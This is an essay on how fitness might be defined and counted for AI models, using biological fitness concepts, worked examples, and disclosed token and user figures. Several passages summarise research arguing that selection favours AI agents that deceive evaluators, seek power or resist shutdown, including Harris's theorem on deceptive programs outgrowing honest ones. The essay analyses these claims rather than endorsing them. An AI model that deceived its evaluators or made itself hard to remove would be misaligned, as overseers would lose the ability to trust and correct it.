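# Defining and measuring fitness for AI models and agents

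## What fitness means and why the word is applied to AI

In biology, fitness is an organism's success in surviving and leaving descendants. The word originally meant vigour, or how well an organism fitted its surroundings, and concerned survival more than reproduction. As Sober (2001) recounts in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, biologists later widened the meaning because natural selection acts both on traits that help an organism reach adulthood and on traits that affect how many offspring it then has. If an egg has a probability *p* of becoming an adult, and an adult leaves *e* offspring on average, the organism's fitness is *pe*, so a robust but sterile animal has a fitness of zero.

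Fitness is the number of copies or descendants that an entity leaves, or is likely to leave, over a stated period. The entity does not have to be alive, so the term can apply to AI models, which people copy, modify and abandon in large numbers. Several researchers now argue that this process will shape later AI systems.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. There are often billions of them, stored in a file. A computer runs the model by loading and executing this file, and each active process is a running copy. Many copies can run at the same time. Lo and Zhao (2026) mention in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI had roughly 10,000 AI agents working at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many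 steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and providers commonly bill by the token.

Releasing a model means making a particular version of it available to others. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access to copies running on machines it controls. A derivative model is made by training an existing model further on new data, compressing it or merging it with another.

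### Absolute fitness, relative fitness and the selection coefficient

In biology, absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle, according to *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026). A variant with an absolute fitness above 1 grows in number, and one below 1 declines. The offspring of an open-weight AI model could be the derivative models that people make from it within a year. If model A has four derivatives and models B and C have two each, their absolute fitnesses are 4, 2 and 2.

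Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by the population's average. The average here is 8/3, or about 2.67, so A has a relative fitness of 1.5 and the other two have 0.75 each. Multiplying a variant's share of the population by its relative fitness gives its share in the next generation. If the parents drop out of use at the end of the year, A's share goes from a third to a half.

The selection coefficient, *s*, is a variant's proportional advantage or disadvantage per generation relative to a chosen reference variant. If the reference has a fitness of 1, the other variant has a fitness of 1 + *s*. If A leaves twice as many offspring as B, and B is the reference, *s* is 1, an advantage of 100%.

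| Model | Offspring (absolute fitness) | Relative fitness | *s*, with B as reference | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If the process continues and every offspring is as prolific as its parent, A's share rises from a half to two thirds and then to four fifths. Its relative fitness meanwhile falls from 1.5 to 1.33 to 1.2, although A itself hasn't changed, because A makes up a growing part of the average it is compared with. The selection coefficient stays at 1 throughout, so it is better for comparing one year with another, but it depends on the choice of reference. With A as the reference, B has a disadvantage of 50%, which is equivalent to A's advantage of 100% over B.

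Relative fitness also doesn't show whether the whole population is growing. Offspring numbers of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 would give the same relative figures as in the table, even though all three kinds of model would be heading for extinction. Smith and colleagues add that relative fitness can't be compared between populations. An image generator with a relative fitness of 1.5 among image generators isn't necessarily fitter than a chatbot with a relative fitness of 1.2 among chatbots.

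### Offspring left, offspring expected and scores assigned

The figures in the table record realised fitness, the number of descendants a variant actually left. Model A may have left four because it is cheap to run and easy to adapt, or because the writer of a popular tutorial happened to pick it. Expected fitness is the average number of descendants one would predict from a variant's properties. Sober explains this average as the number an individual would leave if it could live its life over and over in identical circumstances. An organism with a 50% chance of no offspring, a 25% chance of one, and a 12.5% chance each of two and three has an expected number of 0.875. An organism can only leave a whole number of offspring, so realised and expected fitness always differ in this example.

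Computer scientists use the word differently. In an evolutionary algorithm, which solves problems by breeding candidate solutions, the designer writes a fitness function that scores each candidate. Eiben and Smith (2015) explain in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that an observer measures fitness in nature after selection and reproduction have happened, whereas fitness in an algorithm exists beforehand and drives them. In one of their examples, a program searches for an equation that fits a set of data. It has a population of 100 candidate equations and scores each by the inverse of its prediction error. It picks 50 parents, with a chance proportional to score, and pairs them at random. Each pair produces two children, which the program mutates, and the parents and children together form the next generation. A higher score makes an equation more likely to become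 a parent but does not change how many children a pair has, so score and number of offspring are different quantities even inside the algorithm.

In *Differences in the Concept of Fitness Between Artificial Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lichocki, Keller and Floreano (2012) warn biologists, who increasingly run such algorithms as experiments, that the two fields use the term differently. Some digital systems depart from the designer's usage. The International Society for Artificial Life uses "implicit fitness" for platforms such as Avida, where the rules determine only when a program may reproduce and the researcher measures afterwards which programs became common. It uses "explicit fitness" where the system sets the value.

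The assigned score has become more prominent with language models. In its survey of earlier work, *EvoAlloc* (2026) describes current program search, in which language models write, revise and recombine candidate programs, and tests or rankings filter them. Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) falls between the two usages. Its fitness function is the amount of computing resources that humans choose to give a program's descendants, based on performance at other jobs or on human judgement. People assign this number, as in an algorithm, but it measures resources that the program needs to reproduce. A public benchmark score, by contrast, bears on a model's fitness only to the extent that people copy and build on high scorers.

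### The circularity problem

Suppose an analyst reports that a family of models spread because it was the fittest and, when asked how fit it was, points to how far it spread. The report is true but doesn't explain why the models spread. Opponents of Darwin's theory have long made this complaint about the phrase "survival of the fittest", and biologists have often given them grounds for it. The *Fitness* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 defined the fittest individuals as those most effective at leaving gametes to the next generation. Under that definition, the claim that the fittest leave the most descendants cannot be false.

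Defining fitness by how well an organism's traits solve the problems in its environment doesn't avoid the circularity, because a problem on this account turns out to be anything that hinders the organism from leaving descendants. There is also no way to list those problems or add up how well an organism solves them.

Most philosophers of biology have preferred the propensity interpretation, which Robert Brandon proposed in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979. It treats fitness as a probabilistic tendency that an organism has because of its properties and its environment, much as a glass is fragile because of its structure, even if it never breaks. In the simplest version, *x* is fitter than *y* in a given environment if *x* is more likely than not to leave more offspring than *y*. Fitness then helps explain how many offspring an organism leaves but is distinct from that number. The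 fitter of two variants can still leave fewer offspring, and a claim about which is fitter can turn out to be wrong. Similarly, an AI model that is cheap and easy to adapt may have a high expected fitness but a realised fitness of zero if its developer withdraws it a week after release.

Expected offspring, the obvious measure of this tendency, can mislead badly when the number of offspring varies over time. In Brandon's example, one organism leaves two offspring every year and another leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two, but after ten generations the steady line has 1,024 members and the fluctuating line has 243, because growth multiplies and a year with few offspring reduces the population in every later year. Sober takes a starker case from the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen, in which a population has a 90% chance each year of growing by a tenth and a 10%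 chance of falling to 30% of its size. Its average growth rate is 2% a year, yet it is almost certain to die out. The right measure is the geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the growth factors for n years and taking the nth root. In this case it gives a loss of about 3.4% a year.

Chance within a single generation can also make fitness depend on population size. Suppose two individuals leave exactly two offspring each, while two others each toss a coin to decide between one offspring and three. Both pairs have an expected total of four offspring, but the steady pair's expected share of the next generation is about 52%, because a share is a quotient, and the expected value of a quotient is generally not the quotient of the expected values. The population geneticist John Gillespie corrected for this by subtracting from the average number of offspring the variance in that number divided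 by the population size. Sober pictures the four individuals as cows in the corners of a large pasture, none affecting any other. The number of cows doesn't influence how many calves each one has, but it still affects their fitness. He concludes that fitness in such cases is not a propensity of the organism, since it depends partly on the size of the population. The correction is negligible in populations of millions but may matter among a handful of competing models.

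The period over which to count is also open to dispute. A variant can lead for ten generations and be extinct after fifty. Sober sees no contradiction in this, as long as anyone who reports a fitness states the period. He compares it to two babies, one with a better chance of reaching age 20 and the other with a better chance of reaching 60.

Brandon responded to these complications by defining fitness as expected offspring minus "some function" of the variance, where the form of the function depends on the case. According to the Stanford entry, this is a template for indefinitely many measures rather than a definition. In 2013, Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey offered a single formula that defines fitness as the long-run growth rate of an individual's descendants, averaged over all its possible futures, as the number of generations goes to infinity. The formula handles the known counterexamples.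 For example, it ranks an organism certain to leave one offspring above one that leaves none or two with equal probability, because the second organism's line will almost surely end eventually. AI models' lines of descent go back only a few years, so a limit at infinity is of little help in analysing data about them.

Another objection is that counts of descendants cannot, on their own, separate fitness from chance. Suppose past counts suggest that two variants reproduce in the ratio 7:3, but the next generation comes out at 5:5. The difference may be due to chance, or the 7:3 estimate may have been wrong. Older counts do not settle the question, because chance may have affected them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that one needs evidence of fitness other than descendant counts, namely some knowledge of how a variant's traits help it in its environment. With AI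 models, such knowledge is sometimes easy to get. The cost of running a model and its licence terms are on record, and an investigator can ask whether they affect uptake before checking which models were most widely adopted.

Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, maintains that the propensity interpretation survives these objections. Her version ties the tendency to heritable physical traits and specifies the environment, the population and the number of generations, which settles the period over which fitness is measured and allows for population size. *On geometric mean fitness* (2022), a contribution to a dispute over whether the geometric mean is *the* definition of fitness, argues that no single measure is always correct, because the right one depends on the question and the model's assumptions. That seems the sounder position for anyone who has to measure fitness. The objections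 seriously weaken the idea that one formula captures fitness everywhere. They do much less to weaken the distinction between an organism's tendency to leave offspring and the number it actually leaves, which keeps explanations based on fitness from being circular.

### The fitness of a model and the fitness of a trait

Evolutionary biologists are usually more interested in the fitness of a trait than in the fitness of one animal. In Sober's example, tuna dorsal fins interest them more than Charlie the Tuna does. They usually define a trait's fitness as the mean fitness of the individuals that have it. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012) calls an individual's fitness "token fitness" and a trait's fitness "type fitness". "Token" here means a single individual, not a unit of text.

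If models A and B in the three-model example are small enough to run on a laptop and C is not, the small models leave (4 + 2)/2 = 3 offspring on average and the large one leaves 2, so smallness has a selection coefficient of 0.5. But B is also small, and it did no better than C. If A also has the most permissive licence, its extra offspring may have nothing to do with its size. The average correctly summarises how the small models fared, but it cannot by itself identify smallness as the cause, and three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of licence.

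Philosophers disagree about whether trait fitness is ever a cause. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, quoted in the Stanford entry, regard it as a measure of evolutionary change, not a cause of it. Others hold that it reflects real differences in how individuals cope with their surroundings. The statistical reading may be enough to forecast which traits will become common, but someone who hopes to alter the outcome, for instance by changing what buyers reward, needs the causal reading.

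### Why the question arises for AI

The best-known claims about selection among AI systems concern traits. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI agents that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. He reasons that an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to perform better, and firms will adopt and copy the agents that perform better. He uses Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. He also cites the Price equation for support, a general formula for the change in a trait's average between generations. He uses "fitness" to mean the degree to which an AI system propagates.

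The circularity problem also arises in Hendrycks's account of selfishness. He describes selfish behaviour partly as behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others. Read strictly, this makes it true by definition that selection favours selfishness. His argument still has content because he also names traits, such as deceptiveness or a loose attitude to rules, that an investigator could identify without knowing how far an agent has spread. Finding out whether agents with those traits leave more descendants requires counting the descendants.

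Lo and Zhao use a different count and reach a more conditional conclusion. Their individual is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power sufficient to run one copy of a reference model, and its offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle of training and deployment. An "aligned" instance spends part of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on replication. Occasionally a failure strikes every instance of a lineage at once, and humans may then restore the instances that have served them. If failures have a 2% chance per cycle and alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which a fifth of the instances are aligned. This result assumes that humans restore only aligned instances and offer no other reward, and that a lineage cannot restore itself. Under these assumptions,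 the first failure would wipe out a purely self-directed lineage, but anyone who counted offspring over a period without a failure would correctly record the self-directed instances as fitter for that period. Lo and Zhao instead use expected logarithmic growth, which is another form of the geometric mean. Their result depends on that choice, and just as much on humans being able to tell the two kinds of instance apart. If humans restore instances indiscriminately, the fastest-growing lineage has no aligned instances.

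Both papers speak of natural selection among AI systems, but they count different things. Harris counts a third, the computing resources that humans allot to descendants. The choice of measure matters even when everyone agrees on what an offspring is. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* found that in laboratory competitions between strains of yeast and of *E. coli*, the choice of mathematical scale, time span and reference group could change how mutants ranked. With AI models, people also disagree about what counts as offspring. A closed model that served more tokens than any rival in a year would be the fittest by that measure, but its fitness would be zero if measured by public derivative models, because nobody outside the company can build on its weights.

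## Choosing what to count as reproductive success

Hendrycks uses the broadest definition of fitness proposed for AI, the degree of propagation. He compares AI systems to goods and services, which spread further and faster when demand for them is high. In his example of web browsers, each person who downloads Google Chrome helps to propagate it. Microsoft also propagated it, in a sense, when it replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which is based on the same underlying technology. An analyst will record each new Edge user as a loss to Chrome when counting downloads, but as a gain when counting copies of the shared technology.

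For AI models, propagation combines at least three processes. A model survives if people keep using it. It multiplies if more machines run the same weights. It produces successors if people, or other AI systems, make new models from it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. When a company trains an improved chatbot from its current one and switches every user over, the old model has a successor but no running copies. Another model might run for years on a few hospitals' computers without being copied to more machines or used to make a new model.

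Biologists can combine survival and reproduction, as in Sober's formula *pe*, because both belong to one life cycle. The same method works for models. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of staying available for a year, and that it gets ten derivatives on average if it stays available and none if it is withdrawn. Its expected number of derivatives is five. But adding running copies to derivative models is unjustified, because there is no natural way to decide how many running copies equal one derivative.

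### Four tests for a measure

A usable measure counts the same kind of thing throughout, which is easy to get wrong with AI because one product name often covers many sets of weights. If an analyst compares three years' use of a chatbot service with the use of a single open-weight release, the service will look fitter partly because its total combines the use of several models.

The count also needs a time window of the same length for every model. By the end of December, a model released on 1 January has had eleven months longer to collect derivatives than one released on 1 December. Counting only the derivatives made in the six months after each model's release removes that advantage.

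The measure of fitness must not be defined by the trait under study. Hendrycks argues that selection will favour self-preserving behaviour, and compares an AI that is simple to deactivate with one that is tightly integrated into daily operations. The second is more likely to remain in use. If fitness means remaining in use, self-preservation is an advantage almost by definition. Counting successors instead leaves open whether self-preservation raises fitness, and it could lower it. A system that is hard to remove may get in the way of its own replacement, so its developer may build the next version from something else.

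Finally, whatever an analyst counts as success has to pass traits on. Hendrycks points out that this does not require biological reproduction. The Price equation needs only some similarity between one iteration and the next, and even a model trained from scratch can resemble earlier ones if developers reuse an architecture, a dataset or a training environment. But each route transmits different traits. A copy of the weights has all of the original's behaviour. Distillation passes on behaviour that appears in the outputs used for training. Reusing an architecture passes on the design, and perhaps little of the behaviour. Counting the models that share an architecture would therefore reveal little about whether deceptiveness is spreading. Gaining a million users doesn't pass on any traits by itself, although their payments may fund a successor.

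### Computing resources for descendants

Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives the most exact definition, equating a program's fitness with the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. It models a future in which AI programs design their own successors, and humans, who still control the computers, decide only how much each program's line expands.

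In each generation, a program has some probability of designing each possible successor. Suppose a program runs on 100 units of computing power and has a fitness of 3, so its successors receive 300 units in total. If it designs program X with a probability of 70% and program Y with a probability of 30%, X gets 210 units and Y gets 90. In general, if *y*ₘ is the computing power of program *m*, *f*ₘ its fitness and *Q*ₙₘ the probability that *m* designs *n*, then program *n* receives the sum of *Q*ₙₘ*f*ₘ*y*ₘ over all its possible parents. The process then repeats with the new programs. Harris assumes that no design recurs, so the possible histories form a tree that branches forever.

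It may seem obvious that fitness will rise in such a process, and Ronald Fisher published a theorem to that effect in biology in 1930. If offspring are identical to their parents, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. In the earlier example of models with 4, 2 and 2 offspring, the average is 8/3 and the variance is 8/9, so the average should rise by 1/3, to 3. It does, because model A then makes up half the population.

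The theorem fails when offspring differ substantially from their parents, and a program designed by another program may have little in common with it. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than its parent. Average fitness can fall towards zero, and selection cannot prevent this because there is never more than one kind of program to select from.

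A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to how much its line of descent will grow. Harris instead uses the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which the whole line grows per generation. The exponent is the limit of the *s*th root of *Z*(*s*) as *s* goes to infinity, where *Z*(*s*) is the size of the line after *s* generations, starting from one unit. It is a geometric mean over generations of the average fitness within each generation.

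A program with a fitness of 3 might have descendants that all have a fitness of 1, while a rival with a fitness of 1.5 has descendants that all have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the first line has 3 units and the second has 1.5. After two generations both have 3, and after three the second has 6 while the first still has 3. Their exponents are 1 and 2, so the second line eventually makes up almost the whole population, even though measuring fitness in the first generation alone would favor the first line.

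A descendant's exponent can equal its ancestor's but never exceed it, since the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. Evolution in the model therefore works by elimination, and if all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's shrinks to a negligible share. But an equal exponent does not guarantee survival. A line whose fitness is always 1 keeps its size, while one whose fitness is *t*/(*t* + 1) in generation *t* shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, although both have an exponent of 1. The exponent, like Pence and Ramsey's formula, is a limit at infinity, so it is of little use with only a few years of records.

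According to Harris, it helps fitness rise if every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean is then at least η*f*\*, where *f*\* is the highest fitness that any program can reach or approach. If η is 10% and *f*\* is 10, this guarantees a growth factor of only 1, and average fitness may fluctuate indefinitely.

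A stronger condition, η-locking, is enough. Every program must have at least probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and reproduces only itself. Suppose again that η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 10. At least a tenth of the offspring of unlocked programs are locked, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 9 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 9.5 will outgrow both the unlocked population and any less fit locked line. The same reasoning applies to a locked line at 9.9 or 9.99, so average fitness approaches 10. In practice, locking would resemble keeping old versions and continuing to give them computing power for as long as they earn it. A developer that retires each version when the next one appears lacks this safeguard.

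The result depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, a new program can be so fit that it outcompetes all the earlier locked lines, and most of its offspring can be failures. If this keeps happening, a large share of the population may have zero fitness at any given time, even while average fitness reaches ever higher values.

### Rewarding usefulness and the appearance of usefulness

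Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits likely to make an AI spread, because either can persuade people to adopt it. Harris proves a theorem about these two traits. In the theorem, a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two are assumed to evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both contributions.

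If capability can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 4, the highest possible fitness is 10. A population of perfectly capable and honest programs has a fitness of 6, and programs that are equally capable but also deceptive outgrow it. The same reasoning applies to any other quality that adds to fitness independently, such as a familiar brand name. So the theorem shows what happens if deceptive designs are reachable and evaluators reward them, not that deception will arise. If deception used resources that a program needed for real work, a program might not be able to reach both maxima, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

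Harris tentatively recommends allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the criteria, but they would gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. It is uncertain how well this would apply to real systems, because the model leaves out communication between AIs, strategic behaviour and the merging of separate lineages. Merging is already a common way to make a derivative model.

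Computing power does well on the first three tests. It is the same kind of thing for every program, the model tracks it in each generation, and its definition mentions neither capability nor deception. It does less well on inheritance, because a company may devote a large amount of computing power to a successor that shares almost nothing with the program that designed it. The line would then grow even as its traits disappeared. Harris also at one point describes fitness as a program's number of descendants, which is proportional to computing power only if every descendant receives the same amount.

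### Benchmark scores as a stand-in

Benchmark scores are public and easy to collect, which makes them a tempting substitute for counts of descendants. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) explicitly makes this substitution. It treats a whole trained model as the organism, performance on benchmarks that cover many tasks as fitness, and fine-tuning, distillation or the training of the next generation as reproduction. Training within a single run counts as an organism's development, not as evolution.

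Dalla Riva tested part of this theory on very small language models. The heritable trait was the proportion of bracket-containing program code in a model's training data. Performance was how much better a model predicted code with balanced brackets than the same code with its brackets scrambled. Models trained on code without brackets scored −0.002, which means they predicted both versions about equally well. The score rose to 0.46 when 10% of the training code contained brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. In a simulated population where a model's chance of becoming a parent depended on its performance, the average proportion rose from 47% to 89% over 25 generations.

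Performance predicted copying in this experiment because the experimenter had set it up that way. Dalla Riva says the same theory applies elsewhere only if a model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, its fitness depends only on its own performance and not on which other models are present, and the mix of tasks stays roughly constant. Dalla Riva considers these conditions more plausible in controlled populations than in commercial markets.

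Proportionality is a demanding condition. Suppose two open-weight models score 84 and 80, and 100 developers each choose one to build on. If they choose in proportion to the scores, the models get about 51 and 49 derivatives. If every developer chooses the higher-scoring model, it gets all 100. The scores predict the order correctly in both cases, but the higher-scoring model's selection coefficient is 5% in the first and infinite in the second. A ranking by score can therefore correctly predict which model will spread without indicating how fast.

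Ranking models by benchmark score may not even put them in the right order of reproductive success. A closed model can top every benchmark and leave no public derivatives. A company that needs a model to run on a phone will ignore a higher-scoring one that doesn't fit. Distribution also matters. In Hendrycks's browser example, Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer because people had to use it for certain websites and couldn't remove it. Scores are most likely to predict copying when the candidates are similar in size, cost and licence, the tasks resemble what adopters need, and adopters are free to switch.

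Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, applies fitness to single components of a model, using 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one part of a model and test it again. Spiro treats the relative change in the score as a fitness effect, analogous to a selection coefficient. If removing a component lowers a score from 80 to 76, the effect is −0.05. Among the 568 experiments that removed a component completely, 68% of removals were harmful, 19% were neutral and 13% were beneficial. In the biological studies Spiro uses for comparison, the beneficial share is 1% to 6%.

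Nobody counted offspring in these experiments, and a model that loses 5% of its score won't necessarily have 5% fewer descendants. It may have none because it never leaves the laboratory, or people may adopt it instead of the full model because the missing component was expensive to run. The size of the effect also depends on the scale. When accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, it changes by about 1%, but the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, a change of 50%.

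Spiro attributes the high share of beneficial changes to engineers trying modifications they expect to be useful. The share also depends on how the data were gathered. None of the 140 experiments that Spiro collected by hand were beneficial changes, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. Spiro also concedes that removing parts of any modular system, such as an airliner or a large piece of software, might produce a similar spread of effects. The results help in judging how sensitive AI architectures are to change, but learning which architectures reproduce would require counting how many later models adopted each component.

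### Persistence without reproduction

Some biological systems make it hard to say what an offspring is. A quaking aspen sends up new trunks from its roots and can cover a hillside. It has thousands of offspring if each trunk is an individual, but it may have none if the whole clone is one tree. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard used clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems to argue that one can assess fitness by comparing how well lineages persist. In a later article, he argued that a community of termites and their symbiotic fungus can evolve by natural selection as a single individual, even though models based on populations and reproduction cannot fully accommodate it.

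Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) also discuss a "selection for function" framework in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*. It emphasises the persistence of arrangements that work, not only reproduction.

A commercial AI assistant resembles the termite community more than a single termite. It may consist of several models, a search tool, filters and written instructions, which its developer replaces one at a time. Nothing in its history looks like a birth, but the assistant can last for years and change in response to competition. To measure persistence, one could list all the assistants on the market on a certain date and record which are still operating three years later.

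Measuring persistence requires a rule for deciding when something is still the same assistant, since a brand name can stay the same after every component has been replaced. It also requires that the assistant be in use. Otherwise every archived model would count as a success, since a file of weights can sit on a disk indefinitely at almost no cost. Even with good rules, persistence is only a yes or no at each date, so it doesn't distinguish an assistant with a hundred users from one with a hundred million. It is also unsuitable for studying resistance to shutdown, because the trait and the measure would be nearly the same. Persistence is most useful for systems that people continually rebuild and seldom copy.

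### Control of energy and other resources

Biologists have also proposed measuring fitness by resources. Alfred Lotka argued in 1922 that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of energy through living things, and *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* describes him as equating fitness with the ability to obtain energy. In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), Leigh Van Valen defined fitness as control of trophic energy, the energy that organisms get from sunlight or food.

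Van Valen imagines two grass seedlings that each spread over a field by sending out side shoots, which stay connected in one field and separate in the other. A geneticist who counts individuals would call the second plant vastly fitter, although the fields contain the same amount of grass and the biological difference is trivial. Counting running copies of an AI model presents the same difficulty. An operator can serve 64 users with one process that handles their requests together or with 64 separate processes. Counting processes makes the second arrangement look 64 times as successful.

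Counting resources also captures growth that involves no reproduction, which Van Valen calls expansion. He cites a projection that the genes for blood group A would fall from 21.5% to 20.5% of the human total within about 35 years, because most of the large and fast-growing populations had relatively few of them. This change did not require any population to die out or split. Similarly, a chatbot's habits of expression can become more common simply because its service gains users faster than its rivals do.

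One problem with this measure is that a model that needs twice as much computing power as another to do the same work would count as twice as fit. Van Valen avoids this by subtracting the energy that an organism wastes, stores or uses for maintenance. He calls the remainder, which is available for growth and reproduction, expansive energy, and estimates it at about 2% of the total for both modern humans and a palm. The equivalent for an AI model would be the computing power used to launch additional copies and train successors, excluding what is used to serve existing users. Developers know this figure for their own models, but outsiders rarely do.

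Van Valen also uses the term "surrogate resources" for things, such as water in a desert, that organisms compete for only because they lead to more energy. Revenue is a surrogate resource for AI models, since a developer can spend it on computing power, but also on other things.

In 1980, Van Valen, in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, turned to the question of time. He defines an organism's fitness as the sum of all the expansive energy it can expect in future, with a weight for each moment:

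*F* = ∫ *e*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

Here *e*(*t*) is the expected expansive energy at time *t* and *w*(*t*) is the weight, which is arbitrary but must be the same for everything being compared. He would choose weights that decline slowly.

The weight given to later years can change which model ranks as fitter. Suppose one model's expected computing power for expansion is 100 units this year and 100 next year, and another's is 40 and 240. If next year counts half as much as this year, the totals are 150 and 160, and the second model is fitter. If next year counts a quarter as much, the totals are 125 and 100, and the first is fitter. Van Valen holds that evolution has no natural unit of time and that selection on different time scales can act in opposite directions. He concludes that no concept of fitness can be both general and precise.

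One part of his theory applies poorly to AI models. He treats the supply of energy as roughly constant, so one species can gain only what others lose. Computing power is scarce at any given moment, but the total grows as companies build data centres, so a model can use more of it while its share falls. An analyst should therefore report both the amount of computing power a model uses and its share of the total.

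### An invented example

Imagine three models over one year. The first is a closed chatbot. Its developer uses its weights to train one successor and moves most users to the successor before the year ends. The second is an open base model, a general-purpose model that other developers adapt. The third is a small utility model that filters spam on phones.

| Measure over the year | Closed chatbot | Open base model | Utility model |
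|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies of the original weights | 12,500 to 2,500 (×0.2) | 10,000 to 15,000 (×1.5) | 10 million to 40 million (×4) |
| New models made from it | 1 | 900 | 3 |
| Computing power of the model and its descendants, in data-centre chips or their equivalent | 100,000 to 500,000 (×5) | 20,000 to 60,000 (×3) | 1,000 to 4,000 (×4) |

The utility model is the fittest by running copies, the open base model by derivatives and the closed chatbot by computing power. Persistence doesn't distinguish them, because all three are still in use at the end of the year. With the base model as the reference, the utility model's selection coefficient over the year is 1.67 by running copies, 0.33 by computing power and −0.997 by derivatives. An article could truthfully report from the same table that selection strongly favours small models or that it strongly disfavours them, depending on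 whether it counted running copies or derivatives.

The chatbot's copy count would be the most misleading figure on its own. The chatbot's original weights have almost disappeared, but its one successor runs on 480,000 chips, while the base model's 900 derivatives share 30,000. A simple count of derivatives treats that successor the same as a derivative nobody uses. But if the question is which model's traits will appear in the widest variety of later models, the answer is the base model, and computing power is irrelevant.

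The example also shows that the choice of measure can determine the result. If a researcher wants to know whether open weights are an advantage, counting outsiders' derivatives would guarantee that the answer is yes, while measuring computing power would allow either answer. A fair comparison might also count successors made by a closed model's own developer, though outsiders would have to rely on what the developer discloses.

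It is better to begin with the question and report the one measure that fits it than to combine the three rows into one index. Someone would have to choose the index's weights, and different choices would produce different winners.

| Question | What to count | Suitable period | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are a model's weights spreading to more machines? | Running copies at the end for each copy at the start | Weeks or months | One process may serve many users |
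| Which models do developers build on? | Derivative models per parent | The same age for every parent | Most derivatives may go unused, and closed models can't compete |
| Which lineage is gaining resources? | Computing power of a model and its descendants, as an amount and a share | At least one change of generation | Descendants may have few of the original's traits |
| Which systems last? | The share still in use at a fixed age | Several years | A name may outlast everything behind it |
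| Which models do people use or pay for most? | Tokens served or revenue | Months | Demand may lead to copies or successors but is neither |
| Does a component improve a design? | Change in benchmark score | None | The result concerns performance, not fitness |
| Is a trait such as deceptiveness spreading? | Descendants of models with and without the trait, and how many of them have it | One generation or more | The route of descent may not transmit the trait |

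## Counting running copies, usage and revenue

Developers of closed models rarely publish how many copies they run. Some announce how many tokens their models process or how many people use an app, and companies that pass requests between customers and models publish market shares. Outsiders have to estimate the number of running copies from these figures, which companies release mainly for customers and investors.

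### Developers' own figures

Google discloses two token counts, one for customers' direct use of its models through an API and one for all its products. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that models such as Gemini were processing 7 billion tokens a minute for direct API customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that this figure had reached nearly 32 billion by October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. For all products, Google's *Q3 earnings call*, the published text of Pichai's remarks, gives over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, when direct API use was about 0.3 quadrillion. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives a later total of over 3.2 quadrillion.

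The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of real usage. If a model starts to reason at length before answering, and its average answer grows from 500 tokens to 1,500, the total triples even if users ask the same number of questions. This makes tokens a poor measure of popularity, but it matters less for estimating the number of running copies, because longer answers do keep more copies busy.

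Counts of users are harder to connect to a particular model. The Gemini app had 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier. That figure is for the app, so it can keep rising after Google has replaced every model behind it. A person who opened the app once that month also counts the same as one who used it all day.

Business surveys also fail to show which models firms run. The US Census Bureau, for example, regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the answers show how widely firms have adopted it. Asking for the model's name would help only a little, since many employees use AI inside other software and don't know which model it calls.

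### Traffic through gateways

A gateway is a service that gives customers access to many developers' models through one connection. Its operator can use the same method to count tokens for rival models, which no single developer can do.

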